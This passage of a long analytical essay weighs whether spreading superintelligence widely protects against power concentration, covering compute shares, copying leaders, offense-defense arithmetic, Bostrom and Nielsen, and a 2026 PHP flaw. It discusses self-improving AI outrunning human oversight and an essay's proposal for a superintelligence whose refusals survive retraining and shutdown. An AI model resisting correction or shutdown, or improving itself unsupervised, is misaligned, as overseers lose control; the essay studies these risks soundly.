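Zuckerberg says several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, in which case their systems could check one another. He doesn't want to rely on this, because he sees no reason to expect benevolence from a superintelligence that people don't direct. He proposes instead that Meta, the other leading laboratories and the cloud companies build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement and still devote "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

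In his own example, people would fall far behind even with a majority of the hardware. Suppose self-improving systems get 10% of the world's computing power and people's agents get 90%. If the self-improving systems are 100 times as efficient, they have 10 units of effective power against 0.9. By the same formula, people would stay ahead only if self-improving systems got no more than about 1% of the computing power. Building more data centers doesn't help if the proportions stay the same.

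The remedy can work with a larger share if every efficiency gain passes quickly to the agents that people use, which would keep *k* close to 1. But each laboratory would have to give its customers the benefit of its best methods instead of saving them for its own research. It would also have to avoid moving more hardware into self-improvement, even though a rival that cheated might win everything. A promise from Meta alone would achieve little, because a laboratory that kept its promise would be the easiest to overtake.

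Outsiders would also need to check whether the promises were being kept. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power, with outside evaluators working inside the company. The remedy would need something like this from every serious competitor. METR's visit showed how hard that could be, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". People who want power to stay spread out might welcome competitors learning from that evidence, but a company in a race has a strong reason to prevent it.

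If alignment works, an AI could improve itself on its owner's orders, which would give the owner the hundredfold advantage and create the kind of monopoly Zuckerberg opposes. His account of self-improvement leaves out this case, because he writes that an AI improving itself is "by definition" advancing its own goals. He adds that this is not inherently harmful as long as people keep the balance of power.

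Kaplan is stricter, arguing that the uncertainties about alignment mean developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. That rule is hard to follow in a race, because a laboratory that checks each step loses ground to one that doesn't. Alexander describes the same problem with Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, except that here Dr. Amoral can pull ahead without Dr. Good's research.

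### Can the others copy the leader?

A lead is dangerous only while others can't copy it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a general form of this idea, the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The name comes from a proof about certain games, in which the first player could adopt any winning strategy the second player might have.

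The assumption is reassuring when there are many holders of obedient superintelligence, because it implies that none of them has to get ahead of the others to avoid being overpowered. Someone with 2% of the world's resources who sees a rival grow rich from fusion power can build fusion plants too, and still have about 2% afterwards.

Christiano uses the assumption as a premise for other arguments and discusses several ways it can fail. If people cannot align their AI, they cannot use it to copy other people's strategies. People who care less about the long run will invest less in gaining influence over it, so their share of that influence will shrink. And some people may hand their resources to an AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time" but doesn't share their values. Solving alignment would remove the first problem, but people could still be short-sighted or choose the wrong system.

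Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, raised a deeper objection in the comments. He argued that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, and asked how a user could tell the AI to copy a rival's strategy that is too subtle for the user to understand. Christiano replied that he has broader orders in mind, such as making money while ensuring that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. The AI would then use everything it knows, including things the user doesn't, to judge which resources are useful.

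Christiano's answer is plausible if people give such broad orders. But someone who approves every step will fall behind someone who delegates the whole campaign, so a careful owner can lose power to a reckless one even if every system is perfectly obedient. This competition pushes everyone toward the kind of delegation that is hardest to supervise.

The assumption also compares groups of similar size, so a million people with a millionth of the resources each can match one large actor only if they act together. Some strategies also cannot be copied after the fact. If the leader disables its rivals' data centers, knowing how it did so will not help them.

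### Old capabilities spread while new ones appear

The practical effect of copying depends partly on cost. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They identify two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. More actors can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and an actor with a given budget can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). A follower can therefore match last year's best performance while the current leader has moved on to something new.

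A laboratory with a large budget benefits from falling costs and can also spend more, so it usually discovers new capabilities first. Its advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Once cheap models can diagnose an ordinary infection almost perfectly, a better model adds little. But a small lead can matter a great deal in direct contests, and Pilz and colleagues mention trading and law as possible examples. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's example of a superintelligent lawyer, because if the slightly better lawyer usually wins, people with last month's model are at a disadvantage.

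Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes the same pattern among today's models. Open models lower the cost of tasks they have learned to do, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay in days between each open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

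Other measurements mostly agree. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. By Mozilla's figures, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months, but Epoch's two averages don't show it closing.

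Public benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because followers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag by four to six months where the test data is public but by eight to ten months where it is private. The true gap is larger still because some closed models can't be tested by anyone outside the companies that built them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above the company's best public one.

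If we treat a lag on benchmarks as a rough lag in efficiency, 93 days at sixfold annual progress again makes *k* about 1.6. A lag of ten months makes it about 4.5, so the leader would need around 18% of the world's hardware to outweigh everyone else. The followers are therefore close enough to rule out an easy takeover by a small laboratory, but not by a very large firm or a government that controls several such firms. This conclusion would soon stop holding if research accelerated as in the example of ever-faster doublings.

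Training a strong model takes less computing power than many people assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. This suggests that many developers could get enough computing power to follow if they knew how, and backslashN worries that monitoring large computing clusters will not stop them. Vladimir Nesov replies that the statement covers only "most" models, so it may leave out the strongest. Patel and Han's results suggest that a follower would need the leader's data more than its model design. The data is harder to reconstruct from a research paper, although distillation can transfer some of what the leader's model learned from it.

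Rivals could also catch up by stealing models. Pilz and colleagues list industrial espionage among the factors that influence how capabilities spread. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product without collecting the data or paying for the training. If rivals stole the latest model every six months, the leader's efficiency advantage could never exceed six months of progress, or about 2.4-fold if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

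Stolen weights do not come with the hardware to run millions of copies. Theft would most likely benefit intelligence services and well-organized criminals, not the billions of people whom advocates want to empower. Better security would keep a dangerous model away from these groups, but it would also protect the leader's advantage. Someone who wants both safety from criminals and a balance of power therefore needs better security and a way to share capability deliberately, such as releasing it in stages.

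### Access without control

Most people will never train a model or own a data center, so for them wide distribution means hosted access. Goertzel's objection to relying on a single host follows from the overtaking condition. In a dispute with the host, a user controls none of the hardware, so their share *s* is zero, and multiplying it by a hundred leaves it at zero. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* raises the same objection, that "access is not power", against Zuckerberg.

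A host can cut off its users, but hosted access still gives them real power against anyone else, such as a landlord or an employer. Users also keep what they made with it. If a hospital develops a vaccine with a hosted superintelligence, it keeps the vaccine even if the host cancels its account. And if there are several hosts, a user who loses one can switch to another, unless the hosts act together or a government orders them all to refuse.

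Whether a host would cut someone off depends on what it would lose. It might lose billions by disconnecting a whole country but almost nothing by disconnecting one troublesome journalist, so hosted access gives the least protection to individuals, the people Zuckerberg most wants to empower. Meta promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot read a user's information. This would make the journalist harder to pick out, but wouldn't stop the company from closing an account or giving its own staff a stronger model. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, loosely estimates that AI companies already run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

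Nobody can withdraw open weights, but people who hold them may be stuck with an old model while the publisher moves on to newer ones. To stay independent, people need some control over hardware and a reason to expect that they will get the next model too.

Countries have more to bargain with than individuals do. An essay by the research group Forethought considers what middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do if American companies build superintelligence. It predicts that, by default, these countries will be left far behind, and that building their own frontier models probably wouldn't let them catch up. But some of them supply chips and chipmaking equipment that the United States needs to stay ahead of China. They could demand access on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused,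 they could threaten to sell to China instead. The essay acknowledges that this is far outside what politicians would consider today.

The essay suggests several ways to make a promise of access harder to break. Middle powers could host secure data centers in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies, or use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. Later they might demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centers if the United States broke the agreement. In a dispute, a country could seize a data center on its own soil, but seizing the hardware would not give it the next model.

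Access might be enough to keep these countries economically strong. Companies that invent general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value they create, and much of the rest could go to skilled workers and the owners of factories and trusted brands outside the United States. If competing AI companies undercut one another, their customers would keep even more of that value. This is less likely if AI can soon replace the skilled workers and run the factories.

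As a fallback, the essay proposes that middle powers insist on a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States crush them. To be binding, the refusal would have to survive retraining, new laws and an attempt to switch the system off. The American government would in effect have to give an AI some military and political power permanently. Other countries would also struggle to verify the arrangement, because they could not learn from inspecting the model's training whether people with other AIs could later overpower it.

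This kind of bargaining could protect a few dozen countries without protecting their citizens, who would depend on their own governments for access. The essay also acknowledges that keeping more countries powerful could make war more likely and make it harder to prevent harm from technologies that favor attack. Countries would also need to bargain early. Chips are valuable to the United States while it is still racing China, but other countries may have nothing left to trade once American superintelligence can design and build its own supply chain.

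## When does giving everyone the same capability favor attackers?

Keeping all holders of superintelligence equally capable helps deter a would-be ruler, who has something to lose if the others resist. It does little to deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care what happens next, so defenders have to make that person's attack fail. Whether they can depends on the balance between offense and defense, which may shift when both sides become more capable.

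### Equal effort, changing results

The balance between attack and defense can shift even when both sides increase their spending in proportion, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* If $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million may not overcome $2 million, though people often assume it would. For example, extending a wall from half a border to the whole border doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as useful, because invaders can no longer go around it.

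Their model of software flaws works the same way. Suppose a program has ten flaws that its makers don't know about. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and attackers and defenders search independently. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have missed it. If each side spends *x* units, attackers find *x* flaws and defenders miss a fraction (10 − *x*)/10 of them, so attackers can expect *x*(10 − *x*)/10 usable flaws.

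| Effort by each side | Flaws attackers can expect to use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives attackers more usable flaws. Once both have searched a lot, defenders have found nearly all of them. Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort, so giving everyone a superintelligent security expert could make a program much less safe or perfectly safe, depending on how far the search goes. If attackers get ahead, reaching ten units of effort while defenders are still at five, they can expect five usable flaws, twice the worst figure in the table.

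Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of ground invasions. They also find that this pattern occurs if attackers can exploit gaps at first, defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, full coverage of a point stops attacks there, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 90% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits. If the enemy fires 10 missiles, one hits on average. If it fires 1,000, about 100 hit, even though the ship also fires 100 times as many interceptors. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

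The software result is also limited because the model covers a single round in which nobody adds new flaws. If programmers introduce flaws faster than defenders find them, defenders never reach full coverage. The model also leaves out the work of fixing the flaws defenders find. But AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this would help defenders. The shared blind spots that make a crowd of AI reviewers less useful would also affect attackers' tools.

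Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism, the cases that most worry critics of wide distribution, to future work. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favor attack in one field and defense in another. They think attackers often have an advantage because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Even if everyone has the same model, people with poor internet access or little technical knowledge may be unable to use it to defend themselves.

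### The arithmetic of many holders

The software model has only one attacker. Suppose defenders have found eight of the ten flaws. An attacker who finds one flaw at random then has a 20% chance of finding one that still works. If ten attackers each do this independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Wide distribution adds attackers as well as defenders, so the model needs to include the number of attackers.

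Let *N* be the number of independent holders of superintelligence, *p* the probability that each attempts a catastrophe in a given year, and *d* the share of attempts that defenders stop. A given holder causes a catastrophe with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The chance that at least one of them does so during the year is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*N*

If each of a million holders has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and there is no defense, the risk of at least one successful attack that year is about 63%. There is one attempt a year on average, but some years have none and others have several. If defenders stop 90% of attempts, the risk falls to 9.5%. They have to stop about 99% to bring it down to 1%.

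| Holders | Expected attempts per year, at one in a million | Yearly risk with no defense | Share defenders must stop to keep yearly risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | None |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 100 million | 100 | Nearly 100% | 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.999% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly *Np*(1 − *d*), so to keep it the same with ten times as many holders, defenders can let through only a tenth as large a share of attempts. Meta wants to reach billions of people. If its agents would help with such an attack, its plan belongs at the bottom of the table or below it. Even a 1% yearly risk adds up to about 40% over fifty years.

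Real holders are not independent. One attack may inspire others, so attempts may come in bursts. If they come ten at a time, once a decade on average, the yearly risk without defense falls from 63% to about 10%. With a defense that stops 99% of attempts, bursts barely change the risk, unless ten attacks at once overwhelm the defenders.

Whether defenses fail independently matters more. Suppose we are 99% sure that a defense stops every attack of some kind, but if we are wrong it stops none. With a billion holders, the risk in the first year is about 1%. If the defense instead lets through a random 1% of attempts, about ten get through every year, and a catastrophe is almost certain. Wide distribution is therefore much safer with a defense that closes off a whole method of attack than with one that catches most attackers individually. But if an all-or-nothing defense fails, many people will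 be ready to exploit it.

### How many people would try?

The one-in-a-million figure is close to a guess in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction regardless of the punishment. He argues from the variety of human motives, which include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

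This figure is a share of people, but the formula uses a yearly rate. If each such person makes one attempt over thirty years, the yearly rate is about one in thirty million. Without any defense, a million holders would pose a risk of about 3% a year, and defenders would need to stop only 70% of attempts to cut that to 1%. With a billion holders, they would still have to stop 99.97%.

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg says that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He also says there is too little precedent to be confident either way. The record is evidence that few people both want to cause such harm and are able to. But it doesn't show how many want to but can't, and superintelligence would help those people most.

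The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause the apocalypse and had money to put toward it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recounts that by the mid-1990s the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and that its leaders had turned from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. The cult ran chemical and biological weapons programs. Its several attacks killed dozens of people, but far fewer than it could have killed with the materials police later found. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

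In the formula, *p* is the chance that someone wants to cause a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that such a person has the skill to make a serious attempt. If only one in a thousand of these people has the skill today, an obedient superintelligence could raise *p* up to a thousandfold without making anyone more malicious. Better tools for defenders would also raise *d*, but *d* will differ from weapon to weapon, and a well-advised attacker will choose a weapon for which it is low.

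In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking, though people often claim there is one. This is a good objection to claims about the past. It applies less to a world with superintelligence, where the supply of skill would change abruptly, but critics of spreading superintelligence widely still need to explain which attacks would become easier and why.

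### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks us to imagine that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

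Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would speculate about the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Eventually a few people would start destroying cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments respond with informers, frequent raids on homes and harsh punishments, such as execution on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse.

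Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better governed. He counts civilization as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies or world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

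An attack that is hard to carry out can still threaten civilization if it is destructive enough. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. So it is only partly reassuring that an attack would still take a superintelligence, a laboratory and months of work.

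Some of the dangers in Bostrom's paper don't involve malice. For example, an action might save each person who takes it a small part of their income but devastate civilization if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. A user-aligned superintelligence looking for ways to save its owner money might find many such actions, and most of the people who took them would be ordinary, so counting terrorists leaves this risk out.

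Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe:

- **Restricting technology.** Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself. He does favor holding back especially dangerous technologies and developing protective ones first.
- **Changing people's motives.** This wouldn't help much. If a thousand people would make the attempt and one is enough, persuading 500 of them changes almost nothing.
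- **Preventive policing.** States would have to be able to stop practically anyone who began preparing an attack.
- **Global governance.** Some authority would have to stop states from using the technology themselves and make every state police its own population, since one careless country could endanger all the others.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might require. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behavior. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. The system would have to exist before the dangerous discovery, because there might be only hours or days of warning.

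Bostrom doesn't endorse this system. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also notes that, for the hypothesis alone, a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. But people who want wide distribution because they fear tyranny are trying to prevent that kind of concentrated power.

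So if the hypothesis is true, we can't distribute superintelligence widely and leave everything else as it is. We might distribute it widely and police everyone closely, or restrict access and police people less. Hanson worries that reasoning from such extreme scenarios leads to bad policy. That is a strong reason not to build the Panopticon because of a thought experiment, but a weaker objection to Bostrom's modest proposals, such as having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

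### Nielsen on aligned superintelligence

Bostrom's argument is about technology in general. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that even an aligned superintelligence could take only a few years to discover dangers that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find.

He starts from the premise that a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. People will want superintelligence to understand nature as deeply as possible because the benefits are enormous. He expects that understanding to include what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity or kill most people.

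A developer can train its system not to reveal such a recipe. But Nielsen thinks armed forces, open-source groups and people who value truth above caution will choose different limits, and they can use the same alignment techniques to build less restricted systems. Aligning one system well therefore doesn't stop others from spreading the capability. It may even bring the danger sooner, because a system that does what its customers want is a better product and attracts more investment. Nielsen believes much alignment work has made things worse for this reason.

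This is a serious challenge to wide distribution because it applies even under the assumption most favorable to distribution, that every system perfectly obeys its user. The risk then depends on what users can do with their systems, and one of those users may belong to a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

The weakest step in the argument is from "useful for harm" to "cheap, simple and impossible to defend against". Nielsen says that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, and his nuclear example is partly evidence against this step. After the weapons designer Ted Taylor hinted at how simple a bomb could be, at least two people worked out plausible designs, but as far as anyone knows nobody built one, probably because they couldn't get the fissile material. Whether nature allows something worse is an empirical question.

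*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) improves the argument by treating vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 even the great powers could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizable share of the world's resources, and Nielsen thinks bioengineering is now putting world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller actors. This version of the argument requires only that the resources needed to cause a catastrophe keep shrinking faster than the world's defenses improve, not that a single perfect weapon exist.

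Nielsen thinks that could happen because society defends itself through institutions, which move slowly. He compares the problem to fire. We protect houses with safer materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by making matches that can't burn houses down. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these protections by 2014. The comparison offers some encouragement for wide distribution, because people can live safely with something dangerous in every kitchen. But people learned to control fire in cities by having many fires, and they can't learn that way about a danger that could kill most of them the first time.

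Nielsen doesn't think alignment is enough, but he doesn't conclude that one company should control superintelligence. He favors building up defenses and improving governance outside the AI companies. He also hopes for forms of surveillance that keep people safe without giving the watchers unchecked power, such as checking DNA orders while keeping them encrypted. He admits that nobody yet knows how to do this well enough.

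### Is one undefendable weapon enough?

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the conclusion that Nielsen avoids. It assumes that advanced AI could make extremely destructive weapons cheap and that the cost of training such an AI falls quickly. It argues that if governments let the capability spread, they will later need increasingly invasive enforcement to control it, and that even this enforcement will eventually fail.

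The author argues that deterrence might restrain a few states but breaks down as more actors acquire the weapons. So if some of the weapons favor attackers, the only way to stop their use is to keep people from getting them, which requires a central authority with a decisive advantage over everyone else. The author expects the American and Chinese governments to take over their countries' laboratories and jointly act as that authority.

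Giving everyone the same capability can favor attackers because they can choose which weapon to use. Good defenses against hacking, drones and most pathogens don't help if there is another cheap weapon that nobody can stop. Suppose there are twenty kinds of weapon, and defenders have an independent 95% chance of coping with each. The chance that they can cope with all twenty is 36%. One proposed example of a weapon they couldn't stop is mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize.

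The argument against giving everyone unrestricted superintelligence follows from its premises. If a million people can each end civilization and nobody can stop them, one will probably try. But the post doesn't establish that such a weapon exists, and some of its reasoning is too pessimistic. It claims, without a derivation, that spending on defense must grow exponentially as threats and actors multiply, while attackers' costs grow only linearly. Defenders don't always have to pay for separate protection against each threat, since one good air filter, for instance, protects against many different germs.

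The argument also allows some kinds of wide distribution. Under it, ordinary people could use superhuman medical researchers, as long as a central authority first made sure that the systems would refuse to design weapons. This is hosted access with strict limits, which could spread most of the benefits without spreading control. The post is therefore a much better argument against open weights than against letting billions of people use superintelligence.

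The author's reassurance about the people at the center is less convincing. The argument is that, with enough abundance, a few slightly altruistic rulers would be enough to give everyone a very good life, and they could use their own undefendable weapons to deter the others from stopping them. This assumes that the right few people will have the weapons and will be willing to threaten catastrophe on behalf of strangers.

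### Can stronger defenders solve the problem?

Zuckerberg's main reply to fears of misuse is that he expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. In Meta's essay, he compares this to ordinary life, where citizens can own dangerous tools but the police and the army have more weapons and better intelligence.

Such an advantage helps defenders a great deal in the model with ten flaws. If defenders put in twice as much effort as attackers, the most attackers can expect is 1.25 usable flaws instead of 2.5. If defenders put in ten times as much, the figure is 0.25, and by the time attackers have found one flaw, defenders have found all ten. So Zuckerberg is probably right about threats that defenders can remove by searching harder.

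He is less likely to be right where thinking isn't the main obstacle. A better model could design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to make billions of doses and deliver them. Defenders also have to spread their effort over everything worth protecting, whereas attackers can concentrate on one target. If a weapon favors attackers strongly enough, no realistic advantage will be enough for defenders to stop it.

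The reply also means less of the equality that made wide distribution attractive. Zuckerberg wants society to ensure that defenders always have greater power and resources, and in practice many of these defenders would work for the government. If they are strong enough to stop any group of citizens from attacking, they may also be able to stop citizens from resisting an abusive government. A society could try to control this advantage through courts and elections, but citizens would then be relying on those institutions more than on their personal superintelligence.

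### Can authorities control the physical steps?

A weapon design can't hurt anyone until somebody builds the weapon. Zuckerberg wants governments to limit harmful materials because he expects physical components to be easier to control than the spread of knowledge.

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that controls on materials can work. The basic physics has been public for decades, but Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody believes that any terrorist group has ever had one. Such controls also block a whole method of attack, so they still work when a billion people have superintelligence. They don't require restricting AI, so supporters of wide distribution can accept them without contradicting themselves.

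The controls work only if the weapon needs something rare and recognizable. They would fail in Bostrom's story, where a weapon can be made from glass, metal and batteries, and they do nothing about an attack carried out entirely on computers. Superintelligence would also help attackers look for substitutes. For example, a cheaper way to enrich uranium could remove the obstacle that has kept nuclear weapons scarce, so Bostrom wants to discourage research into laser enrichment.

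This is still the best of the replies, because we can check it one material at a time and improve it before superintelligence arrives. But it has to work in every country that has the relevant equipment. People who favor wide distribution can reasonably aim for tight controls on the dangerous steps and loose controls on knowledge, although they can't promise that every future weapon will require a step that can be controlled.

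### Does the power to threaten protect the weak?

A commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that cheap offense-dominant weapons would be a good thing, because the powerful have always exploited people who couldn't hurt them. Being useful doesn't protect people, the commenter says, since slaves were useful too. Firearms let a peasant shoot a knight dead, which the commenter calls "basically why we have democracy now". The commenter expects everyone else to end up like the people of North Korea if only the powerful can make threats.

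The commenter is right about an important weakness in the post. It relies on rulers' altruism, but people also enjoy power over others, and a comfortable life that a ruler can take away isn't secure. The commenter's argument is stronger once rulers no longer depend on human labor.

But the history is doubtful as stated. Many societies had firearms for centuries without becoming democratic, and the commenter offers no evidence that guns, rather than taxes, mass armies or organized labor, led to democracy. North Korea illustrates that a weapon can protect a government from other governments, which isn't evidence that ordinary people would be safer if each of them had one.

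A rebel can also aim a gun at a tyrant and put it down when the tyrant gives in, whereas an engineered pathogen would kill the tyrant's victims too, probably before it reached the tyrant's bunker. The threat to release one is credible mostly from people who don't mind killing their neighbors, and nobody should want such people as protectors. The commenter thinks small groups could harm the strongest powers but never defeat them, but if the harm were a pandemic, everyone else would still be in danger.

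The post and the comment both assume that the ability to do great harm protects whoever has it. The post would leave this ability with a handful of decision-makers, some of them kind, while the commenter would spread it among the public. The chance that at least one holder will do great harm rises with the number of holders, which is a strong reason not to spread the ability that far.

Powers that hurt a government without killing bystanders would better address the commenter's concern. Citizens can refuse to pay taxes, leak secrets, block roads or shut down the computers that officials depend on. Superintelligence might make all of these tactics more effective, and a society could recover if somebody misused them. It's uncertain whether they would be enough against an automated army, but mass-casualty weapons wouldn't reliably stop one either.

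## What do computer security and biology show so far?

Computer security should be an easy test for wide distribution to pass. Once someone fixes a program, copying the fix costs almost nothing, and defenders can run the same AI models as attackers. If wide access doesn't clearly help defenders there, it will probably help them even less against disease, where people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine or drug.

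### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, contained two dangerous flaws for more than a decade, as Whittaker recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). Under certain conditions, they let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Security researchers call the pair PHP2Shell.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer fixing another problem in 2024 first noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory, but nobody found a way to exploit this. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software or making PHP easier to knock offline. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the developers, calls the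 delay "a structural failure".

AI-assisted audits ended the delay. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began examining PHP under an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet. Twelve days later it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Another company, Wiz, found a second way to exploit it later in August. Repairing the flaw became the Foundation's top priority, but the patches came out only on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report.

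One reason was that the same mistake could occur in many parts of the code, and missing one instance would mean another release. Volker Dusch, who works on AI security at the Foundation, also explained why distribution took so much coordination (Barnes, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, 2026). The PHP project publishes source code, which Debian, Red Hat and others turn into the software that people install. The team gave these distributors the patch in advance. It also worked with firewall companies so they could block attacks on sites that updated late.

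The plan began to fail on October 20. The flaws' identification numbers started circulating online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. Copies kept spreading after the company deleted it, as Greig describes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). The Foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. Then Chainguard, a company that had received the patch early, published repaired software more than six hours before the official release. Attackers can study a repair to learn where the flaw was, and Dusch said anyone can now turn a patch into an attack much faster.

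Some attackers already knew about the flaws. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on October 17, four days before the patches. Whittaker thinks highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had arrived.

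Many attackers tried to exploit the two PHP2Shell flaws, but few succeeded. By the morning of October 26, a research laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses making attempts in the first five days, but found no public attack that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. The best public evidence of success came from decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, where attackers ran 35 commands on October 24. Karimi warned that his servers' setup favored the attack, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (2026). Two days later, the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws and gave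 federal agencies until October 29 to fix them.

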